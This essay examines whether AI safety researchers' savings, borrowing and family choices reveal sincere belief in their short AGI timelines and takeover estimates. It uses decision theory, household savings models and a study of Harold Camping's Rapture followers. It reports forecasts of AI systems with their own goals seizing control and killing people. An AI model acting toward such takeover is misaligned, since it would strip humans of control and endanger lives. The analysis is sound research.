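# Do AI safety researchers act on their stated AGI timelines? The behavioural evidence and its limits

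## The sincerity question and why people look at behaviour

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. AI safety researchers study how to keep powerful AI systems under human control and stop them from doing harm. They work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and nonprofits. Some say publicly that AGI will probably arrive within a few years and may kill everyone. People mostly argue about whether such statements are true, but there is also doubt about whether the researchers believe them.

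Nobody can inspect a belief directly, so doubters look at whether forecasters pay into pensions, take out long loans, have children or bet money on their forecasts. CyrilB (2025), in *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, asked members of an online forum who feared an early death from AI, "Are you living as if you believe that?" By September 2026 the question had reached the newspapers. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether such a risk was a reason not to invest in a pension, and pointed out that humans had an almost 90% chance of still existing in 2030. At those odds, a pension loses about a tenth of its expected value, which is seldom enough to make it a bad investment.

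### Timelines and p(doom)

A timeline is a person's probabilities for when AGI will arrive, spread over many years. People call it short when much of the probability falls within about ten years. Listeners tend to hear a single date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, and many readers took its title for a prediction. The group later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians (the year by which each of them thought arrival as likely as not) were somewhat later. The two are compatible. Suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and spreads the remaining 53% thinly over the decades after. Their most likely year is 2027, but they still think AGI is more likely than not to come after 2029. They could open a savings account in 2026 without contradicting their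 timeline.

Timelines also refer to different milestones. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers the term "human-level AI" because experts use "AGI" in such different ways, as she explains in an essay that a forum user shared under the title *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*. Some forecasters avoid this problem by defining their own thresholds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, forecast the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI systems and fire all its human researchers than keep the world's best researchers and have no AI. They wrote on 10 November 2026 that this point would likely come during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all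 white-collar work would arrive before 2028, an estimate of timing that includes no probability of catastrophe.

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI killing or permanently disempowering humanity. People often give this figure without stating a deadline, conditions or a definition of doom, all of which affect it heavily. In April 2023 the safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that building powerful AI would lead to an AI takeover and about a 50% chance that humanity would somehow ruin its future within ten years of building it, and newspapers reported the 50% figure.

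Christiano's more recent figures show how much a timeline and a p(doom) can differ. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if developers do not slow down. He gave about a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the same year. So he thinks it quite possible that superintelligence arrives and people keep control of it, at least for a while.

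AGI timelines and p(doom) have different implications for behaviour. Someone who expects AGI in five years, and expects to survive it, has reason to avoid long training for a job that AI will soon do. They may also want more savings than before, since wages could fall while the owners of capital grow rich. Someone who expects extinction in five years does better to spend now and borrow, because they will have no use for money later. A person with a p(doom) of 50% whose median for AGI is 2070 should make much the same household decisions as other people. A critic therefore can't tell whether having a pension plan is inconsistent with predicting "AGI by 2030" without also knowing the speaker's p(doom) by a particular date.

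### What researchers said in late 2026

Christiano made the best-known of the recent statements in Toronto on 9 November 2026, on the first of three evenings of public lectures. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for safety research, and once led alignment work at OpenAI, where he was behind the now standard technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), which quoted the lecture at length, reports that he opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge on Earth, and that people would be as unable to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the three-year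 risk at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would reduce it by slowing development. *'Sock puppets'* reported the three-year sentence without the definition or the coin flip, and most people will have seen it that way.

He had also just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, noted that he sits on its safety committee and that he stressed he was speaking as a private citizen.

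In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that the resignation of Jacob Coxon prompted the statement. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on training models, not on safety, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Two months later Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, went further. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes him as giving "maybe 20%" to the possibility that within a year AI misalignment stops people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage.

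A fourth speaker, Nate Soares, is a borderline member of the group because he is now at least as much an advocate as a researcher. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he has not contributed to his retirement account in ten years and that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

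These figures sound similar, but acting on each would require very different behaviour. One way to compare them is to convert each into the constant yearly risk *r* that gives the stated probability *p* over *n* years, by solving 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ = *p*.

| Speaker | Event | Stated probability | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | over 10% in ten years | over 1% |
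| Soares | humanity does not have a decade | over 50% in ten years | over 6.7% |
| Christiano, podcast | AI takeover | about 10% in one year | about 10% |
| Shlegeris | AI ends normal life | about 20% in one year | about 20% |
| Christiano, lecture | AI takeover, development at full speed | about 50% in three years | about 21% |

The conversion is crude, because nobody in the table thinks the risk is constant (Christiano said that much of the risk he sees lies beyond the coming year) and because the events differ. Still, the highest yearly risk is about twenty times the lowest. A yearly risk of 1%, the lowest figure implied by Hubinger's statement, would hardly change a sensible person's finances. A risk of 20% would change many decisions, at least if the event would make money useless. The charge of failing to live by their words is therefore much stronger against some of the four speakers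 than against others.

### The suspicion

The strongest form of the suspicion is that incentives and recruitment can skew stated forecasts even if nobody lies. A funder with one grant to give will find an applicant who expects AGI in three years more urgent than one who expects it in fifty. Nonprofits and universities sell advice, and advice about a looming danger is in greater demand. Journalists quote the more alarming estimates. Among people who treat a considered p(doom) as a mark of seriousness, stating one is also a way to belong. The field recruits people who already find the arguments persuasive, so its average forecast can drift towards shorter timelines even if every member answers honestly. Stating a forecast also carries almost no risk, because a forecaster whose predicted year passes without AGI can publish an update. A correct forecast of extinction would earn no credit, since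 nobody would be left to give it.

Critics on the left also see a commercial motive. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour interprets the insiders' warnings as a claim that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. On this reading, the technology's potential to end the world implies that it is commercially valuable.

The researchers' calm manner also makes people doubt their sincerity. Wennerberg believes they are sincere but thinks they have trouble convincing others because they are too calm. He argues that most people who gave extinction next year a 10–50% chance would be frantic, whereas safety researchers write careful posts with charts. He contrasts them with Stop AI, a protest group whose members have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates and lived in homeless shelters for the cause, and whom nobody accuses of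 pretending. The contrast explains the public's reaction well, but it is weak evidence of what the researchers believe. Surgeons and bomb-disposal officers are calm too, and people in a research community that prizes a level tone will write that way whatever they feel.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that AI warnings are a plot to lift share prices. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. He adds that the company leaders now issuing warnings issued the same ones before they had companies, and some of them before there was an industry. Both points are evidence against a commercial plot, but they count for less against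 the wider suspicion of self-interest. Academics have grants and reputations to protect, and the survey result is a p(doom), which doesn't show whether the respondents' timelines were short. The early warnings are better evidence because fewer people were paying for such opinions then, but they show only where a belief came from, not what has sustained it since.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to want AI unregulated have spread much of the "follow the money" case against safety advocates. He concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to publicise AI risk and that they deserve scepticism too. Since people on both sides have something to gain, we can't determine what they believe from their interests alone.

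### Four hypotheses

A stated short timeline, or a high p(doom), might have any of four things behind it.

- The claim is sincere and the speaker acts on it. It matches the speaker's private belief, and the speaker's choices shift wherever the stated probabilities are large enough to make a shift worthwhile.
- The claim is sincere but the speaker does not act on it. The replies to CyrilB's question were of this kind, though none of the three people who answered wrote as a safety researcher. One, a university teacher, thought the risk from AI or something else high and meant to carry on as always, content with his family and his job. Another recommended "99% business as usual" to most people. A third wanted to know what living by the belief would even look like, and mentioned the need to stay sane.
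- The speaker believes the claim because it pays or because it fits the group. This is an incentive-driven claim of the self-deceiving sort. It still counts as sincere, since the speaker would give the same answer under a truth serum; the fault lies in how the belief arose.
- The speaker states the claim without believing it. Such a claim is performative, meaning that the speaker makes it for its effect on an audience. Performance alone does not prove disbelief, however. Christiano plainly wanted his Toronto audience to do something, and one can want that while meaning every word.

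Real people will fall between these. A researcher may privately think 10% and say 20% in public, or believe the timeline but exaggerate the danger.

Behaviour is weaker evidence of sincerity than the critics hope. A researcher whose life looks entirely ordinary may never have believed their stated timeline, or may believe it and carry on regardless. A researcher who has cashed in a pension almost certainly believes it, but someone who talked himself into the belief because his friends and employer held it might cash in a pension just as readily. Separating honest belief from convenient belief takes other evidence, about motives and about what happens when the incentives change.

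### Revealed preference

Economics has a formal precedent for trusting choices over words. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, with no assumptions about the satisfaction they feel, an approach later called revealed preference. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of groceries and takes the first, she has revealed that she prefers it, whatever she tells a pollster. If she takes the second next week when she could still afford the first, her choices conflict, and the account of her tastes has to be revised.

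In the dispute over AI timelines, people extend Samuelson's revealed preference method from wants to beliefs. They reason that acting on a false belief has consequences. A researcher who stops saving because they expect the world to end will be poor at seventy if they are wrong, while one who only says it will end risks embarrassment at worst. But Samuelson's shopper knows what is in both baskets, and a researcher deciding about a pension does not know what the world will be like in 2050. The decision therefore reflects both what the researcher wants and what they expect, and an observer who sees only the decision cannot easily separate the two. Economists call this an identification problem.

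### Sincerity and accuracy

Behaviour bears directly only on whether a speaker believes a forecast, not on whether the forecast is right. The media scholar David Karpf, a critic of the AI companies, accepts in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the insiders who sound the alarm are sincere and not just marketing, but he denies that this gives anyone else a reason to agree. He also says that nearly the whole safety community belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement with a shared outlook. If he is right about the overlap, a hundred sincere researchers may hold far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

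Sincere forecasters can miss badly, in either direction. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI progress. Even the most aggressive, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. In November Lifland and colleagues concluded from new estimates by METR, an independent evaluator, that this had happened at Anthropic. The forecasts had been too cautious, whereas people inflating a threat would be expected to err the other way. People with a motive to exaggerate can also turn out to be right. Executives who talked up AI in 2019 had products to sell, but whatever they privately thought, AI had far more room to grow than most people then supposed.

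Sincerity still matters to a listener who cannot judge the technical arguments, because some of these researchers work inside the companies and see models and results that outsiders do not. The public can learn something about that private information from Hubinger's figure if he believes it, but not if he picked it for effect. Even a sincere belief could be mistaken, and knowing about his savings would not show whether it was.

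## What a choice can and cannot reveal about a belief

An observer who sees only a researcher's pension contributions cannot separate what she expects from what she wants. Let *q* be the probability that she will be around to spend her savings in retirement, and *v* the value to her of a dollar then, relative to a dollar now. Ignoring interest, saving one more dollar is worthwhile if *q* × *v* is more than 1. Suppose her contributions show that the product is exactly 1 for the last dollar she saves. She may be certain of reaching retirement and value a dollar equally then and now. She may instead put the probability at 50% and value a dollar in retirement twice as much, or put it at 20% and value that dollar five times as much. Observing the same pension for longer would not distinguish these possibilities.

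### Reading probabilities off bets

Bets seem to avoid the problem, because whoever sets the bet can choose the prize. The statistician Leonard Savage developed this idea into a theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He distinguished states, the features of the world that a person is unsure about and cannot control, from outcomes, the good or bad things that happen to her. An act assigns an outcome to every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of going for a stroll without an umbrella, which means a miserable wet walk if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't. The expected utility of an act *f* is the sum, over all states *s*, of *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)), where *P* is the person's probability for the state and *u* is how much she values the outcome.

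An experimenter can isolate *P* by keeping the prize the same and changing only the event it depends on. Someone who would rather have a prize on heads than the same prize on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. To measure her probability of AGI by 2030, the experimenter can offer her a choice between $100 if AGI arrives by then and $100 if a ticket drawn from a hundred has a number no higher than *n*. The experimenter then raises *n* until she switches to the lottery. If she switches at about 30, her probability is about 30%. Savage proved that when a person's preferences among acts satisfy a short list of axioms, one probability function and one utility function (apart from the choice of scale) together represent all her choices.

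One of Savage's axioms requires that if a person prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it in every state that she thinks possible. Another requires that her choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the prize. Both can fail for ordinary reasons. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, give the example that people prefer a fur coat to a short-sleeved shirt where it usually freezes, but prefer the shirt if the temperature soars. A person's choice between bets that pay in clothes would therefore depend on both her forecast of the weather and her need for a coat. Savage's method works if the prize is worth the same whatever happens, and most people assume that money is such a prize.

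### Money that changes its value

The game theorist Robert Aumann denied that a person's choices always reveal their beliefs. He made the objection in a private letter, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). As Karni and colleagues recount it, a man's beloved wife needs a dangerous operation, and he can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. He thinks her chances are even, but he may still prefer to bet on her survival, because the $100 will be worth little to him if she dies. An observer who used Savage's method of inferring beliefs from bets would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably survive.

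Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers four ways the husband might react to his wife's death. In three of them, he believes she has a 50% chance of dying. If grief would make him cautious, an observer could detect a problem because his preferences would change with the size of the prize. He would rather bet on a one-in-ten event in which she lives than on her death if the prize were $100, but he would choose the reverse if it were $9. If he would enjoy everything half as much after her death, an observer would calculate from his bets that she had a 33% chance of dying. If nothing would matter to him after her death, the observer would calculate a zero chance. These last two cases are more troubling because he satisfies all of Savage's axioms and his bets still give the wrong probability.

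Another of Baccelli's examples, closer to the AI case, involves an expert on a foreign country who believes that a certain candidate will win its election. She also thinks his victory would be so disastrous that she would not care about any money she won from it. Anyone who relied on her bets to predict the winner would be badly misled. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone has a similar problem, because she would not be alive to collect her winnings. This is why the sceptic pays first in prepaid bets.

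AGI that people survive can distort what bets reveal about a belief, because it may change how much money is worth to the bettor. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% probability to AGI within ten years. An observer offers her small bets on both sides, finds the odds at which she is indifferent between them, and calculates her probability by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to her with or without AGI. If a dollar is worth *m* times as much to her with AGI, his answer will be *m*/(1 + *m*), which is too high if *m* is above 1 and too low if it is below 1.

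| What she expects AGI to do | Worth of a dollar with AGI, compared with no AGI | Probability the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0% |
| Make her so rich that extra money matters little | 0.25 | 20% |
| Leave her finances as they are | 1 | 50% |
| Take her job and a quarter of her spending | about 3.2 | 76% |

The 0.25 is only an illustration. The 3.2 follows from the assumptions of a model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026). *Hedging the Singularity* was largely written by AI agents to the specification of Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board. In the model's main calibration, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. The model also assumes that the household is quite averse to risk, so a dollar is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much to it after the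 loss. The household's tastes stay the same and only its circumstances change, but the observer makes the same mistake.

Savage answered Aumann by including the wife's survival in the description of the outcome, so that "$100 and my wife is alive" and "$100 and my wife is dead" are different outcomes. Baccelli objects that this saves the axioms but creates too serious a problem. Savage's theory requires people to rank acts that give the same outcome in every state, and one such act would now yield "$100 and my wife is alive" even in the states in which she has died. Baccelli argues that if the value of money may vary from state to state, choices support only one safe conclusion about belief. If a person cares how a bet pays out in some event, she gives that event a probability above zero. On this view, safety researchers' choices can show only that they give AGI a probability above zero,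 which nobody doubts.

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler devised a more promising remedy, which is to ask the husband hypothetical questions. For example, would he prefer a 60% chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" to some other lottery that also states its probabilities? Since the question supplies the probabilities, his answers depend only on how he values the outcomes. An observer who knows those values can divide them out of the real bets to find the husband's belief. But nobody can offer him such lotteries, so the method relies on what he says he would prefer. It also fails in the worst case, when the husband would not care about anything after his wife's death. His answers can then show that indifference explains his bets, but they cannot recover his probability.

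Critics who study behaviour because they distrust what researchers say still have to rely on what researchers say. To interpret a researcher's savings, they have to ask her what she thinks money will be worth after AGI and believe her answer. This is still some progress, because she has less to gain from misrepresenting that view than from misrepresenting her timeline.

Safety researchers also try to change the odds of the outcomes they predict. Baccelli compares the problem to offering an archer $100 if he misses. The archer may take the bet because he can miss on purpose, whatever he thinks of his aim. Similarly, a researcher may save for retirement partly because she expects her own work to make retirement more likely. Her p(doom) and her savings would then both reflect how much she thinks her work can help.

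### How much should a sincere pessimist save?

A two-period model shows that a sincere pessimist should keep saving even if money would keep its value in an ordinary retirement and be useless otherwise. In the model, a person earns an income of 1, saves a share *s* and spends the rest. With probability *q* she has an ordinary retirement and lives on her savings. With probability 1 − *q* that retirement never comes and her savings are wasted. Her satisfaction is the logarithm of what she spends, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, and satisfaction falls without limit as spending approaches zero.

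She chooses *s* to maximize ln(1 − *s*) + *q* ln(*s*). At the best choice, saving one more dollar reduces her satisfaction now by as much as it adds, on average, later. So 1/(1 − *s*) = *q*/*s*, which gives *s* = *q*/(1 + *q*). The return on her savings doesn't affect this choice. If her savings triple in value, she spends three times as much in retirement, but that adds ln 3 to her satisfaction then no matter how much she saved.

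A person who is certain she will retire saves 50%, one who thinks she has an even chance saves 33%, and one who thinks she has a 20% chance saves 17%. Halving the chance from certain to even reduces saving by only a third, because the less she saves, the worse off she would be if she did retire.

David Denkenberger, an engineer who works on surviving global catastrophes and is not an AI safety researcher in the usual sense, has proposed a simpler rule of thumb. Under his rule, a saver estimates the probability that transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did) will not have arrived by the time they plan to retire, and saves that fraction of what they would otherwise save. He recommends giving much of the difference to charity. The table compares his rule with the model, and includes a saver who is more risk-averse than the logarithm implies.

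| Chance of ordinary retirement | Log utility | Denkenberger's rule | More cautious saver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 44% | 40% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% | 41% |
| 20% | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 24% |

(The cautious saver has a coefficient of relative risk aversion γ of 2, where log utility has 1, and her savings neither grow nor shrink. The general formula is then *s*/(1 − *s*) = *q*^(1/γ).)

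Denkenberger knows his savings rule is a little low. His first calculations suggested that people who want the usual level of confidence that they won't run out of money should save somewhat more, but he thinks most of his readers are young enough to adjust later. He also makes exceptions for people who may soon lose their jobs to AI and for those whose employers match their contributions generously.

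However, the gap between his rule and the formula depends on how much someone would save if she were certain of retirement. Few people save half their income, because retirement is usually shorter than working life and the state pays for some of it. If retirement counts for less in the model, so that someone certain of it would save 10%, then an even chance of retirement lowers her saving to 5.3%, very close to Denkenberger's 5%. The claim that saving falls by only a third therefore holds for heavy or cautious savers, but a typical household with log utility should cut its contributions nearly in half, though not stop them. Learning that a researcher pays into a pension therefore reveals almost nothing about her sincerity. An observer would need to know how much she pays in, and how much she would pay in if she had never heard of AGI.

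Inferring belief from saving is harder still. Someone with log utility who saves a third of her income must put the probability of retirement at 50%. The more cautious saver in the table would save the same share at 25%, and a saver with the risk aversion in Chen's model (γ = 4) would do so at 6%. Impatience raises the implied probability. The saver with log utility would also save a third if she were certain of retirement but cared half as much about her later self as about her present one. People differ considerably in both caution and patience, and few researchers have published an estimate of either.

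### Four futures

In the model, savings are useless in every future except ordinary retirement. AGI could make them useless by killing everyone or making everyone rich, but it could also destroy wages and leave savings as a person's only income. The fourth possibility is that AGI is long delayed. A researcher's timeline alone does not show how she divides her probability among these four futures.

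Expecting extinction soon has the clearest financial implication, which is to spend now and borrow. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) study how extinction and rapid growth would affect financial markets. The online essay that the paper grew out of explains the logic for a household. It starts from a standard formula for the real interest rate, *r* = ρ + σ*g*, where ρ is the discount rate (which includes the risk of death), *g* is the growth of consumption and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending even over time. For one person, *r* is the break-even rate, so she gains by borrowing below it and by saving above it. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to ρ, which is hardly noticeable. A 20% risk adds more than twenty points, which makes almost any loan attractive if she doesn't have to repay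 it soon.

A researcher who saves like everyone else may still think extinction is likely, because she may be planning only for the worlds in which humanity survives. A card player in a losing position reasons similarly when he plans for the one draw that could still save him, since his play makes no difference otherwise. This rule is sound when preparing for survival requires no sacrifice in the worlds that end in extinction. Saving does require one, because she gives up whatever she would have enjoyed buying before the end. But if she follows the rule anyway, she could save like everyone else whatever her p(doom).

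People who expect to be far richer next year have little reason to save this year, as do people who expect extinction. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, Chow and colleagues calculate that raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year lifts the break-even rate from 3% to 31%. A researcher with large debts and no savings might therefore expect either extinction or great wealth.

The formula assumes that a household shares in the growth, and many economists doubt that it would. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) accepts the basic reasoning but objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". A saver cares about her own consumption, which can fall even while the total grows rapidly. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), transformative AI drives capital's share of income towards 100% and labour's towards zero. Anyone who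 lives on wages and expects this has a strong reason to save while the wages last. The result depends on AI being able to do every essential task. If some of those tasks still need people, workers move into them, where they are scarce and well paid, and the reason for extra saving largely disappears.

Chow and colleagues think that critics overrate the problem of unequal gains. They argue that the economy could not grow by 30% a year unless the benefits spread widely, and that market interest rates depend mostly on the wealthy in any case. The first argument may be right about output, but politics partly determines who receives the income. The second, about markets, does not help a researcher with a salary and a small portfolio.

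A long delay changes nothing, and everybody with a timeline gives it some weight.

| Future | Saving | Borrowing to spend | Having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Less | More | Depends on how the parents value a short life |
| Abundance | Less | More | Unclear: money is no obstacle, but waiting costs less |
| Labour worthless, capital keeps its value | More | Less | Probably fewer or later, for parents who live on wages |
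| Long delay | No change | No change | No change |

Catastrophes short of extinction fit badly into this scheme. Chow and colleagues note that people who fear a disaster that would destroy property but spare humanity are thought to save more as a precaution. If survivors of an AI takeover could still own property and spend money, the part of a researcher's p(doom) that covers such outcomes would be a reason to save.

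Under log utility, the saving formula covers all four futures if *q* is the probability that a researcher will live on her savings, whether because she has retired or because she has lost her wage to AI. Suppose two researchers both sincerely say that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before they retire. The first assigns 70% to extinction and 10% to abundance, so her *q* is 20% and she saves 17% of her income. The second assigns 20% to extinction, 10% to abundance and 50% to worthless labour, so her *q* is 70% and she saves 41%.

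### When expecting AGI raises saving

The second researcher still saves less than someone who never thinks about AI, who saves 50%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which people who expect transformative AI can save much more than before. When the AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI workers replace all human ones. The wages then go to whoever controls the AI workers, and richer households get control of more of them.

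Each household's share of the AI workers is proportional to (*k*/*K*)^λ, where *k* is its capital on the day the AI arrives, *K* is the average, and λ sets how much wealth affects the share. At λ = 0 every household receives the same share, as if the government had given each family an AI worker to replace its lost wage. At λ = 1 a household with 10% more capital gets a 10% larger share. When λ is above 0, a dollar saved now earns its normal return and also buys a slightly larger share of all future wages. This extra value grows with λ and with the probability that the AI arrives soon.

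Maresca took his timelines from the forecasts of the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the prediction site Metaculus. When households believe wealth will decide who owns the AI workers (λ = 1), they begin by saving around 80% of output. When they expect equal shares (λ = 0), their saving is negative for the first 5–12 years, because they expect to be much richer later and use up their capital in the meantime. Households with the same timeline and the same log utility therefore make opposite saving choices, depending on how they expect ownership of the AI workers to be decided.

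Maresca calls the 80% extreme and expects that borrowing limits and ordinary habits would reduce it. Other simplifications in his model matter more for judging researchers. All his households hold the same beliefs and start with the same wealth, so they all save heavily and none gets ahead, a form of prisoner's dilemma. Safety researchers with short timelines are a small minority, so one who saved heavily while her neighbours did not would gain on them. Maresca also fixes the total number of AI workers. If investors could pay for more of them, households would compete less over shares of a fixed total, though owning capital would still be profitable.

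Maresca leaves out extinction. If he had given the AI a 50% chance of killing everyone on arrival, the reward for winning the race would have been worth half as much, and households would have had more reason to spend immediately. Chen includes extinction in his model and finds the same tendency in the stock market. Investors in his model pay a premium for AI shares because the shares do well when AI takes their income. This premium shrinks as extinction becomes more likely, because investors can't use dividends if they are dead. Maresca's result therefore applies best to researchers with short timelines and a low p(doom).

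### Which choices have a predicted direction

A short timeline has its clearest effect on decisions about long training. Someone who spends ten years qualifying for a well-paid profession gains less from it if AGI kills her, makes her rich anyway or leaves nobody willing to pay for her skills. A short timeline should therefore make people less willing to start long training for the sake of later wages, whatever they think AGI will bring. It should also make savings that are locked until age sixty less attractive than savings available at any time, because the saver may want to spend the money before she dies or need it when her wages stop. Tax relief and employers' contributions favour the locked account and can outweigh this effect, but a short timeline still makes that account less attractive than it would otherwise be.

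An observer can't predict whether a speaker's timeline should raise or lower her total saving and borrowing without knowing her p(doom) and what she expects to happen to wages. If she thinks extinction by a definite date is more likely than not, she should save less and borrow more. But the effect of extinction risk can be small. Hubinger puts the risk at just over 10% in ten years. If the yearly risk stays the same, a forty-year-old has about a 77% chance of reaching sixty-five, counting only the risk from AI. The log formula then has her saving 43% of her income instead of 50%, a difference that an observer could easily attribute to her rent. Soares puts the risk at more than 50% over the same ten years, which lowers the chance to 18% at most and the saving to 15% or less. That drop is large enough to make his pension worth examining, unlike Hubinger's.

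Having children is not clear evidence of either short or long timelines, even when the observer knows all of this. Of two couples who both expect the world to end in ten years, one may think it wrong to bring a child into it, while the other may think ten good years are well worth having and start trying at once because there is no time to wait.

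## Studies of other people who expected a short future

Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, taught that God would take the saved up to heaven in the Rapture on 21 May 2011. Everyone else would live through five months of horror and chaos until God destroyed the world on 21 October. According to this doctrine, money would be useless to everyone after 21 May. That makes his followers' financial choices easier to interpret than an AI researcher's pension, because an observer has to guess what the researcher thinks money will be worth after AGI. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) used Camping's prophecy to measure how firmly his followers believed it.

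Camping's network, Family Radio, had 164 stations and relays in the United States and spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the date. Journalists reported that believers were spending their savings and closing their businesses. These reports are weak evidence, because journalists look for extreme cases and someone who gives up a business in front of fellow believers may want their approval. Augenblick and colleagues wanted to study choices that other believers could not see and whose financial consequences the experimenters controlled.

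### Five dollars today or up to $500 in four weeks

On 8 and 15 May, the last two Sundays before the predicted Rapture, the economists set up a table outside the hall in Alameda, California, where Camping led a weekly Bible study. Each volunteer received $5 in cash for taking part and then made a decision that could earn them more.

1. She looked at a picture of fifty balls, each with an amount between $1 and $500, and circled every amount that she would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. If she preferred the $5 to all of them, she circled a box that said so. The smallest amount she circled was her cutoff.
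2. A researcher tossed coins to decide whether her choice would count. Some volunteers, picked at random, needed one head (a 50% chance) and the rest needed four in a row (about 6%).
3. If the coins came up heads, the researcher drew a ball from a bag.
4. If she had circled the amount on the ball, she got a cheque for that amount which she could not cash for four weeks. If she had not circled it, she got a cheque for $5 that she could cash at once.

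Nobody gains by misstating a cutoff under this procedure, which is called the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. The cutoff determines only whether a volunteer gets $5 today or the later amount on the ball, and it doesn't change that amount. Suppose she would wait for at least $10 but sets her cutoff at $50 in the hope of getting more. If the ball is marked $30, she receives $5 today, though she would have preferred to wait for the $30. If she instead sets her cutoff at $6 and the ball is marked $8, she has to wait for the $8, though she would have preferred $5 today.

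The amount a believer would need in order to wait for her money depends on how strongly she believes the prophecy. If she is perfectly patient and gives the Rapture a 50% chance of happening within four weeks, she needs $10 in four weeks to make up for $5 today, because there is a 50% chance the later money will be useless. At 80% she needs $25, and if she is certain, no amount is enough.

Someone might also take the $5 because she was impatient, had misunderstood the task or doubted that the cheque would clear. To check for this, the economists gave the same choice to a comparison group, members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, on 14 May. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but they hold that nobody can know the date, so they had no reason to think that money would lose its value on 21 May.

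The economists recruited 27 followers of Camping and 29 Adventists. Before analysing the results, they excluded four of the 27, which left 23 followers. Two were a mother and daughter, excluded because the mother had gone over to discuss the experiment, and the other two turned out to be onlookers.

Of these 23, only one had a cutoff below $500, at $200, and nearly all the others turned down even $500. The median cutoff was $500 and the mean was $487, compared with $7 and about $20 for the Adventists. The Adventists' median implies that a four-week wait reduced the value of a dollar to about 71 cents, which is within the range that laboratory studies usually find. If Camping's followers were equally patient, someone who would not wait for less than $500 must have been at least 98.6% sure of the Rapture. In the questionnaire that followed, most of the followers said they were certain, which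 was consistent with their choices.

### How much the experiment established

The followers chose privately because each had just come out of a meeting of believers, and a doubter might have turned down $500 to keep the others' respect if they had been watching. The economists collected no identifying details, tried to stop volunteers from talking to one another and paid them at a separate station, using the same procedure whatever they had chosen. They also left the most pointed questions about Judgment Day until after the choice, so that nobody would pick the $5 just to be consistent with an earlier answer. The researchers could see the choices, and they helped anyone who was confused and checked with those who had circled nothing.

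Selection is a bigger worry. About a hundred adults attended each group's meeting, and about half of those who reached the consent form declined to continue. Some refused because the experiment looked like gambling or like work on the Sabbath, and Augenblick and colleagues infer that the study lost some of the strictest believers. But followers with private doubts also had a reason to avoid questions about their faith, so the study may have lost some of them too. The people who still came to hear Camping in person that month were probably more committed than the average listener to his radio station.

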